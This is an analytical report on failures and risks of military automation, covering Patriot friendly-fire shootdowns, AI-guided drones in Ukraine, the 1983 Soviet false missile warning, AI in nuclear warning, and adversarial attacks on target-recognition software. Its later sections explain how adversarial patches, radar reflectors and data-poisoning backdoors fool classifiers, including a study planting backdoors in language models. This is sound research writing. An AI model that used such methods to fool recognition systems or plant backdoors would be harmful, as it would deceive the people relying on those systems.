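Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, which the panel thought necessary for heavy attacks, when many missiles arrive in quick succession. In 30 days of war, however, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to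 one.

Patriot looks much more reliable by some measures than by others. It shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. However, two of the eleven engagements in the panel's summary, nearly one in five, destroyed friendly aircraft. A test using only incoming ballistic missiles would have produced the nine good results but neither shootdown.

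A machine-learning classifier could fail in the same way. If its training data contained thousands of missiles but no Tornado descending with a broken IFF, encountering one would be a distribution shift, and its designers would have little basis for predicting how it would label the aircraft. Investigators could read Patriot's fixed criteria and see that they were too broad, but they would have to infer a neural network's criteria from its behaviour.

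One of the faults was known before the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the non-profit research organisation CNA, lists overconfident operators and test procedures that cannot evaluate AI systems among the risks that armed forces tend to overlook. The Mode 4 problem fits neither category, because the exercises revealed the fault and the armed forces did not act on it.

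### What changed afterwards

The British changes mostly concerned the aircraft and the airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm with a control authority after take-off that its IFF was working, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would appear for every kind of IFF failure. The RAF investigators asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people running operations. The Ministry of Defence said that work on the recommendations was under way by May 2004. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, Britain had also taken steps to install a new IFF system in all its Tornados.

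The US Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better data sharing between air defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over a battery's actions, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summed up the panel's criticism by saying that Patriot had too much autonomy. These recommendations do not show how much the Army followed them.

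The "reliable" principle of 2020 is meant to bring about improvements such as tighter classification criteria and a dependable IFF. The cockpit warning and the added operator control fit the "governable" principle because they help people notice a fault and intervene. But the crew that shot down the Tornado could already have held its fire and had no reason to, so more control would have helped only with better information, such as a display showing that the object was on a normal approach to a friendly airfield.

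Several of the causes also lay outside the scope of any AI principle, including a power supply on the Tornado, a flight route and a shipment of radio equipment. A review of Patriot's software alone would have missed them. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the loss as a case of several compounding problems and draws lessons from it for crews who will operate a new air defence system.

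Giving operators more control slows the response, and a crew that has to approve every launch could be too slow against a large salvo. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. One compromise would be to require a second, independent identification when few objects are approaching and to relax that rule under heavy attack. The crew would then have to recognise which situation it was in, possibly without contact with headquarters.

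In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely. The incident shows that identifying friendly aircraft was still a problem after the Patriot repairs. It does not show whether those repairs worked, because a warship uses different equipment from a Patriot battery.

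### If the aircraft had belonged to a state outside the war

In both shootdowns, the crews meant to destroy missiles and hit aircraft instead. These were unintended engagements but not escalations, because neither made the war wider or more intense. A 2019 CNA report on the safety of military AI also lists fratricide (the killing of one's own side) and accidental escalation as separate dangers.

The Tornado case went further along the chain from input to response than the episode with the Chinese ship, because the Patriot crew used force. The chain stopped at the fifth link, where the other side interprets the act. Britain had good reasons to believe that the shot was a mistake, and none of them depended on the quality of Patriot's software. It was fighting on the same side as the United States, a senior RAF officer was on the staff of the air operations centre, and the US Army gave British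 investigators access to witnesses.

If the aircraft had been a military plane from a neighbouring state that was not at war and had strayed into Kuwaiti airspace, it would not have carried the coalition's encrypted codes, so it would have given no Mode 4 reply even with working equipment. Repairing IFF, the remedy that both inquiries stressed, would not have protected it. Tighter classification criteria could have, as could an air picture that included flight plans from the neighbouring state.

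Like Belmark's government, that state's leaders would have had to guess the intent behind the missile, perhaps within hours. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. An immediate American admission would have helped, but the battery's commanders might not yet have known what had happened.

Any escalation that followed would have been inadvertent, or accidental if the battery had fired without a human decision. Better information for the crew might have prevented the deliberate launch, but preventing an automatic one would have required the software to be right or someone to stop it within seconds.

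### Drones that select targets on board

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, hit a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and later accounts largely rely on his article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists believe operators directed the drone to the petrol station and onboard AI then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes further than this evidence allows, because people chose the place. The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon system if it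 selected the tanks itself.

The evidence for that is uneven. Specialists found no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone does not prove that a drone chose its target, because it could have followed a programmed route. Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was genuine. But the modules that reporters saw came from two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia sells the same product to students and start-ups.

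The strongest evidence is the unencrypted data on a recovered module. Ukrainian specialists say it contained images of terrain and code showing which kinds of objects, including propane tanks, the system had been trained to recognise and attack. If they read the code correctly, Russia has built drones whose onboard systems select targets. It is less certain that the 6 July drone was one of them, and the specialists belong to one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, told the newspaper that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

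The drone reportedly failed because it did not fly around a building, not because it misidentified its target. A more reliable drone would have reached the propane tanks and might have killed more people. Local officials say the Russians were deliberately targeting petrol stations and fuel tanks as well as military sites.

Claims about other weapons rest on thinner evidence:

- **V2U.** Ukrainian intelligence says that this Russian drone searches for and selects its own targets, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary.
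- **MS001.** The claim that this upgraded Russian Shahed drone identifies targets by itself comes from a Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post, which Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* relays.
- **Hornet.** An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says that this Ukrainian drone can recognise a Russian truck and select it without a link to its pilot, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.
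- **"Terminator" drones.** A Ukrainian developer says that ten of these attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. The claim appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

The analyst's account of the Hornet explains why both armies want such weapons. A drone that does not need a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams its signals. But without a link, operators cannot recall it or switch it off, so they lose most of their control over it. A built-in timer or geographical limit could restore some control. A drone with neither, flying near the border of a state outside the war, would depend entirely on its own recognition software to tell one country's lorries from another's.

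### The Navy test boat

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test in California, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command". The Navy halted the activity for a safety review, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

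In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, which argues for binding limits on autonomous weapons, Hehir (2026) calls the vessel a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes. People did lose control of the vessel, but "rogue" suggests that its software chose to move, and no public evidence indicates that it did. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* reports that a person with direct knowledge of the accident told Reuters it stemmed from both software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The same source gave the same explanation for a collision in July 2025, when one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

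Both accidents happened in tests, so the Navy could stop and look for the fault. Similar boats now operate in more dangerous waters. In June 2026 a Corsair, an autonomous boat built by Saronic, one of the two companies whose vessels had collided, rescued the crew of an American helicopter near Oman, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The United States and Iran had a ceasefire at the time but still clashed periodically. If an inadvertent command had sent an American drone boat at full speed towards an Iranian patrol vessel there, the Iranian crew would have had to decide within seconds whether the boat was attacking, and any fighting that followed would have been accidental escalation.

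## The Soviet missile warning of 1983 and the problem of rare events

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a Soviet bunker near Moscow falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false. His warning concerned the start of a nuclear war, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado twenty years later was protecting one battery and had only its own display to go by. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so it is very hard to know how far to trust a system that reports one.

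### Five launches and a patch of sunlight

The warning came from Oko, a network of satellites that watched for American missile launches. Its designers took particular pride in having computers decide whether a signal was a launch. That night, a rare alignment of the sun, high-altitude clouds and the satellites' orbits produced reflections that the computers classified as missiles. Like Patriot, Oko did not use machine learning, and it failed in conditions its designers had not prepared it for. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested warning systems.

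Petrov later gave several reasons for disbelieving the warning. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because a smaller one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, even after several minutes. This was limited evidence of a false alarm, because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

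Accounts differ on what he did next. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* says he broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike. In other accounts, he phoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He told the BBC thirty years later that if he had passed it on as real, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors first praised him and then, by his own account, reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the duty log.

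Engineers later corrected the fault by checking Oko's signals against those of a satellite in geostationary orbit. Because that satellite observes the same missile fields from a different angle, the same glare is unlikely to cause false warnings from both.

### How close the Soviet Union came to retaliating

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, questions the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the article, that account has circulated widely in Western media since 1993.

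The main objection comes from specialists on Soviet nuclear forces, who argue that Moscow had organised those forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. By the 1980s it was also preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. Under either plan, they say, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. A satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to retaliate without launching anything. Petrov was also far from the last check, because the computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically and at least three command centres above his own would have assessed it.

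Others think the danger was much greater. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way, since they would have had only a couple of minutes to decide. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. The timing supports his concern, because the Soviet leadership feared a surprise American attack, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the leaders might have struck first if the warning had been confirmed.

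The sceptics describe the procedures in more detail, and their account makes an immediate launch look unlikely, but it cannot show that frightened leaders would have followed the procedures. A preliminary command would also have been risky, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet missile forces preparing to fire and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Human checks, the third link in the chain from input to response, stopped the error. A Soviet missile launch would have been inadvertent escalation, because Soviet leaders would have deliberately ordered it in response to a war they believed the United States had already started.

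### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Earlier false alarms in the American warning system had set off a larger military response. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles because the system had treated a drill as a real attack, according to UPI (2019). Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes after the alarm, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Three more malfunctions set off the warning system within months, writes Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, an American policy group. In one of them, on 3 June 1980, the computers showed 2,200 missiles. The National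 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the defence secretary told President Carter to expect another false alert but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the causes of the false alarms included computer tests and worn-out chips, and the Soviet leadership complained to Washington after learning of the 1979 alarm.

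Petrov's best argument, that five missiles were too few for a first strike, would have failed during the 1979 false alarm at NORAD. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the NORAD displays showed exactly what American officers expected of a first strike, an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers could not dismiss the warning as implausible, so they had to check it against satellite data, which the drill had not contaminated.

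### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

When an event almost never happens, even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. The sensor would raise a false alarm about once every 27 years, a far better record than NORAD's in 1979 and 1980.

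Over a million days, there will be about one attack, which the sensor will very probably detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only one of these roughly 101 alarms is real, so the probability that any given alarm means an attack is about 1 per cent. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore still consider an attack very unlikely, even though the sensor is right on 99.99 per cent of peaceful days.

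Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result and makes it easy to add a second sensor. The officer starts with the odds of an attack, 1 to a million, and multiplies them by how many times more likely an alarm is on a day with an attack than on a day without one. Here that number is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900, so the odds after one alarm are about 1 to 100. If a second sensor with the same record also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the officer multiplies by 9,900 again. The odds become 98 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

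A second sensor that detects nothing is just as informative. It would miss only one attack in 100, so a negative reading lowers the probability of an attack from about 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. This holds only if the sensor could have detected missiles by then, which Petrov's radar could not at first.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows. In a severe crisis, an officer might reasonably put the chance of an attack that day at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. A single alarm from the same sensor would then mean about a 50 per cent chance that an attack was under way. An alarm thus becomes more credible when relations are bad, even if the sensor is no more accurate. The probability alone does not determine how to respond. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is large enough to justify an urgent check, but hardly enough to justify a launch.

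### When both sensors make the same mistake

The 99 per cent figure depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one in every 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also fools the second, such as glare that reaches both. That overlap produces about one joint false alarm in a million days, which is as often as real attacks occur, and the probability that a double alarm is real falls from 99 per cent to about 49 per cent. If the sensors share half their false alarms, the probability falls to about 2 per cent, so the second sensor adds almost nothing.

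| Source of the alarm | False alarms in a million days | Probability that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 1 | 49% |
| Two sensors that share half of their false alarms | 50 | 2% |
| Two sensors with a tenth of the false alarms that share half of them | 5 | 16% |

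Independence between sensors matters at least as much as the accuracy of each. A double alarm is nearly always real if the original sensors have independent errors, but probably false if each sensor is ten times better and they share half their errors. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 had the same type of radar and software, so their agreement was closer to the fifth row of the table than to the third.

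An opponent can use decoys or tampered data to put the same false missile track on the satellite and radar displays, whereas glare would fool both sensors only by chance. The officer can then learn very little from the past false-alarm rate, because the opponent chooses when the alarm happens, and the best time would be during a crisis. A third party might fake a nuclear attack because it wants two nuclear powers to fight. An attacker might also cause repeated false alarms so that officers learn to ignore the system before a real strike.

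With the sensors in the example, requiring two alarms before acting raises the share of attacks that go unconfirmed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. It also allows an opponent who can silence either sensor to prevent confirmation altogether. Governments that fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack will find this hard to accept. They can reduce that fear by keeping forces that survive a first strike, such as missile submarines, so that they can still retaliate after waiting for confirmation.

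### AI in missile warning and nuclear command

According to Su and colleagues, armed forces use, or could use, AI in nuclear command, control and communications to help detect attacks, guide weapons to their targets, and collect and analyse information for decision-makers. How much of this is in service is secret, and the term "AI" covers different things in different countries. When SIPRI published their report in October 2025, nobody had directly linked AI to the warning systems that China and India are building, although several nuclear-armed states had explored using AI in such systems.

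The United States is more open about its direction. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. In March 2026 he said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was describing the analysis of large data streams, not the release of weapons. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll has also said the Pentagon is modernising its nuclear command network while integrating AI and autonomous systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, plans software to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

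A double alarm is credible because the two warnings are independent, and software of that kind could weaken that independence. American policy allows the president to launch land-based missiles before attacking warheads explode, and Su and colleagues note that this policy relies on warning from multiple independent sensors. If one program interprets both the satellite and radar data, a single flaw can make both appear to confirm an attack. The designers could avoid this by sending each sensor's data to the officers separately, through different software, and adding the combined picture as a supplement. The public descriptions do not make clear whether the Pentagon intends to do so.

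Short missile flight times make AI more attractive. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired supersonic BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response. But an officer could hardly examine the software's conclusion in that time, so automation would replace the kind of judgement that Petrov exercised.

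AI outside the nuclear forces also matters because it can influence how leaders interpret a warning before anyone considers a launch. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to its use in intelligence analysis and cyber operations. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how this could happen, since a chatbot's mistake about nuclear components reached commanders through ordinary intelligence channels. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* adds that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting.

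### Whether better AI would reduce false alarms

There is a good case that AI would help. Agahi describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A third kind could detect odd patterns in sensor readings and alert operators to a failing component, which might have caught a fault like the worn-out chips of 1980 before it caused a false alarm. In the example above, cutting a single sensor's false alarms tenfold raises the probability that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. It also reduces the number of occasions for panic.

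The objection is that engineers have no nuclear missile attack to learn from, because there has never been one. Su and colleagues report widespread concern that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train AI for decision support. Developers may turn to large language models to fill the gap, but experiments that placed such models in simulated crises have raised doubts about their judgement. An opponent could also corrupt the training data.

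The two arguments partly concern different tasks. Countries have recorded many test flights and space launches, so a program has plenty of examples for learning what a rocket looks like. It has almost none for learning to tell whether a rocket is the start of a war, and that judgment depends on politics as much as on infrared light. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat. AI is therefore more promising for the first task than for the second.

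Even for the first task, testing covers only part of the problem. Engineers can replay years of recorded sensor data, and since none of those days contained an attack, every alarm in the replay is false. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or about 82 years. Several satellites recording at once could collect this much data sooner, but only if they saw different conditions. Engineers have no real attacks to replay, so they have to simulate attacks to test whether the system would miss one, and a simulation contains only what its makers thought of. Simulated attacks should also be kept well away from the live system, as the 1979 alarm showed.

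Better performance could also make officers less careful. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer whose AI had been right for twenty years would not have that reason for doubt. SIPRI warned in 2020 that adopting AI prematurely could cause nuclear-related systems to fail or be misused in ways that might escalate a crisis into a nuclear conflict. A reasonable compromise would be to treat an AI's output as a possible reason to doubt an alarm but never as confirmation of one. This would use AI's strength in spotting faults, although an opponent could then try to make it classify a real attack as a false alarm.

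### Commitments to human control over nuclear use

Several governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out this principle in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024, those three states and Pakistan endorsed a document from an international summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use them. The Biden-Xi statement matters most politically because it includes China and came from the two leaders themselves. All three are political statements with no means of verification.

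Progress has since stalled. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states supported wording that would keep humans in control of nuclear command. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), Russia called the reference unnecessary and the drafters removed it. The paper concludes that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question as a bargaining chip. That is a lot to infer from one deleted passage, especially since five nuclear-armed states, including China, had already accepted the principle elsewhere. The conference ended without an agreed final document, for reasons that went well beyond AI.

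The existing promises also do not cover the warning itself. If an AI system wrongly reported a massive attack and a president ordered retaliation within minutes, the government would have kept its promise because a human made the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI to assess the threat, or when AI has left them so little time that they cannot decide without it. It calls for independent reviews of nuclear systems, and says these reviews should no longer assume that the technology can be adequately tested. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which steps before a launch must remain under human control.

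Some experts have tried to make the principle more specific. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported in September 2026 that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. He also proposes a ban on AI that attacks nuclear command systems by itself. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, would let only humans decide to begin AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. A rule drawn from the alarms of 1979 and 1983 would go further by requiring at least two sources that share neither sensors nor software to confirm a warning before any leader is told it is confirmed. Each government could adopt this rule alone, since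 it would protect the country from its own mistakes even if its rivals did nothing.

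## Attacks on AI that recognises targets

In 1983, sunlight at an awkward angle happened to set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system, but an attacker can create misleading conditions on purpose. Since 2014, researchers have shown that small, carefully chosen changes can make image-recognition software miss a vehicle or mislabel it, at first in digital pictures and later with printed sheets on real cars. Armed forces use such software to find targets in drone and satellite imagery. Most published attacks aim to hide something, so it is less obvious how they could start a fight between two states.

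### Why small changes can flip a classifier

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label. It receives a black-and-white picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The simplest kind, a linear model, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel and w₁ is its weight. A brighter pixel counts as evidence for a tank if its weight is positive and against one if its weight is negative. The model labels the image "tank" when the score is above zero.

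Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and a photograph of a tank scores 0.6. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by an average of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the score by 1.0, to −0.4, and the answer changes to "not a tank". No pixel's brightness has changed by more than 1 per cent of the range from black to white, and a person would see no difference.

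Random noise of the same size has far less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass every test with randomly noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker. Higher-resolution pictures make the attack stronger. With 40,000 pixels and the same average weight, the same invisible change moves the score by 4.0.

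Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many such sums with other operations between them. They often respond to small changes much as a linear model would, and an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. Woo and Lee (2026) cite a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues as one of the founding accounts of the problem in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*.

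### Altered images, physical objects and poisoned training data

The calculation above assumes that the attacker can change a picture after the camera has taken it. In a military network, that means breaking into a data link or an image store. An intruder with that access could also delete the picture or replace it with an old one, so subtle changes to pixels are useful mainly when people as well as the AI will look at the image.

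In a physical attack, the attacker instead changes the scene that the camera records, by putting a printed pattern, called a patch, on or near an object. A patch covers a small part of the picture but can change that part a lot. In the linear example, a patch covering 200 pixels, or 2 per cent of the picture, moves the score by 1.0 if it changes each pixel by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The patch is visible, but a coloured sheet on a lorry's roof may not seem suspicious. Decoys such as dummy tanks are much older and can fool people as well as software. But a person looking at a patched tank still sees a tank, so patches are most dangerous where software acts without anyone checking the picture.

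Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, long before the model is used on a real target. For example, an attacker might add 200 pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, all labelled "lorry", to a collection of 100,000 training pictures. A model trained on the collection may learn that a yellow square means a lorry and otherwise behave normally. Engineers call such a hidden rule a backdoor. Ordinary tests will not reveal it, because none of the test pictures contains the yellow square, and the backdoor remains until somebody retrains the model on clean data.

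The best-known recent figure on poisoning comes from a study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the model's size. Many people had assumed that larger models would need more. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger word, which users would notice at once, and the figure cannot be applied to systems trained on pictures of vehicles. The study still suggests that a large training set offers little protection by itself, which matters for military systems that learn from commercial or public data.

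### Printed sheets on car roofs

Woo and Lee tested patches against YOLOv3, a widely used detector that draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a confidence score. They had trained it to find cars in aerial pictures. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof of a car. Another was a set of strips 3.2 metres long for the ground around the car. A computer adjusted each pattern to lower the detector's confidence, with a penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce.

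In the digital tests, where patterns were pasted into existing pictures, the optimised roof sheet cut the detector's accuracy from 56.22 to 5.98 per cent. Accuracy was measured by mean average precision, a standard score that counts both missed cars and false detections. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20.01 per cent, so about 36 of the 50 lost points came from covering the roof with any pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised one. The detector's confidence scores support their explanation better, since the optimised sheet lowered confidence by about 73 per cent and the random one by 29 per cent.

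The field figures come from footage of three cars, shot from about 40 metres up on a side street and by a drone about 60 metres above a car park. On the street, the roof sheet reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The ground strips, which had lowered confidence more in the digital tests, left it at 43 per cent in one case and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only if they are in the right place relative to the car, so a change of camera angle or a small placement error can make them less effective, while a roof sheet moves with the car.

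In the car park, the roof sheet reduced the detector's confidence to between 21 and 75 per cent of its normal level. If a detector usually gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, it would miss the car at 21 per cent but still report it at 75 per cent. The field figures appear to come from a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, which Woo and Lee cite beside them, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

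### Why a patch fades with distance

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patches to account for three limits: a printer cannot reproduce every colour, a vehicle has limited flat surface, and a camera high above it blurs fine detail. They tested two-metre patches on simulated vehicles against detectors like the one Woo and Lee used, and against models that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle.

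The patch succeeded against one of the pixel-marking models 69.1 per cent of the time when seen from almost directly above at heights of 19 to 30 metres. The rate fell to 18.2 per cent between 30 and 40 metres and to 3.6 per cent between 50 and 63 metres, because the pattern blurs as the camera gets higher. The pattern had 256 elements across its two metres, so when one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, it averages about seven elements across its width. A sharper camera should record the pattern from higher up, so better optics could make the software easier to fool at a distance. The patch never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

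The researchers also compared patches made for one photograph with a single patch that has to work on all of them. When they designed a separate patch for each of 24 photographs, all 24 succeeded. A single patch succeeded on 41.7 per cent of the same photographs. An attacker in the field cannot redraw the patch each time a drone takes a photograph, so examples that use a patch made for one photograph overstate the threat.

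The detectors were much harder to fool than the pixel-marking models. No patch beat an ordinary object of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. This conflicts with the large effects Woo and Lee found, and the difference could come from the detector, the patch size or the simulator. Nobody has yet run both set-ups under the same conditions.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a patch, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded, which puts the true success rate below 13.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. If that prediction were correct, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of all 21 attempts failing, so the result suggests, but does not establish, that the patch works less well in reality than in simulation. The researchers warn against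 applying the 13.3 per cent limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Reflectors against radar

Many reconnaissance satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwave pulses as the satellite moves and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. Its images are hard for people to read, so analysts rely more on software and are less able to catch its mistakes than they would be with a photograph. An attacker also has less need to disguise changes made to fool the software, because an odd bright spot in a radar image does not look out of place the way a coloured sheet on a roof might in a photograph.

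Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar beam back towards its source. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. The new method searches for reflector positions and orientations that work over a range of angles. In simulation, an attacker who had full knowledge of the classifier and placed four reflectors on and around the target fooled the classifier 69.1 per cent of the time.

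This is a high rate for an attacker who does not know where the satellite will be, but the experiment was entirely simulated. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody had physically demonstrated this kind of attack on such a radar. Real reflectors shift in the wind, stand on uneven ground and gather dirt, and the simulation may not capture all of these effects.

### How far laboratory success carries over to the field

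In all three studies, the attacker had a copy of at least one model under attack. An enemy would rarely have a copy of a military model unless it stole one or captured a drone carrying the software. Otherwise it would have to design the patch on a substitute model and hope that it also worked on the real system. Experiments by Shrestha and colleagues suggest how much less effective the patch might then be. A patch designed for one model outperformed an unoptimised patch by 15.2 percentage points on that model, but by only 3.2 points on a similar model that differed in one main component.

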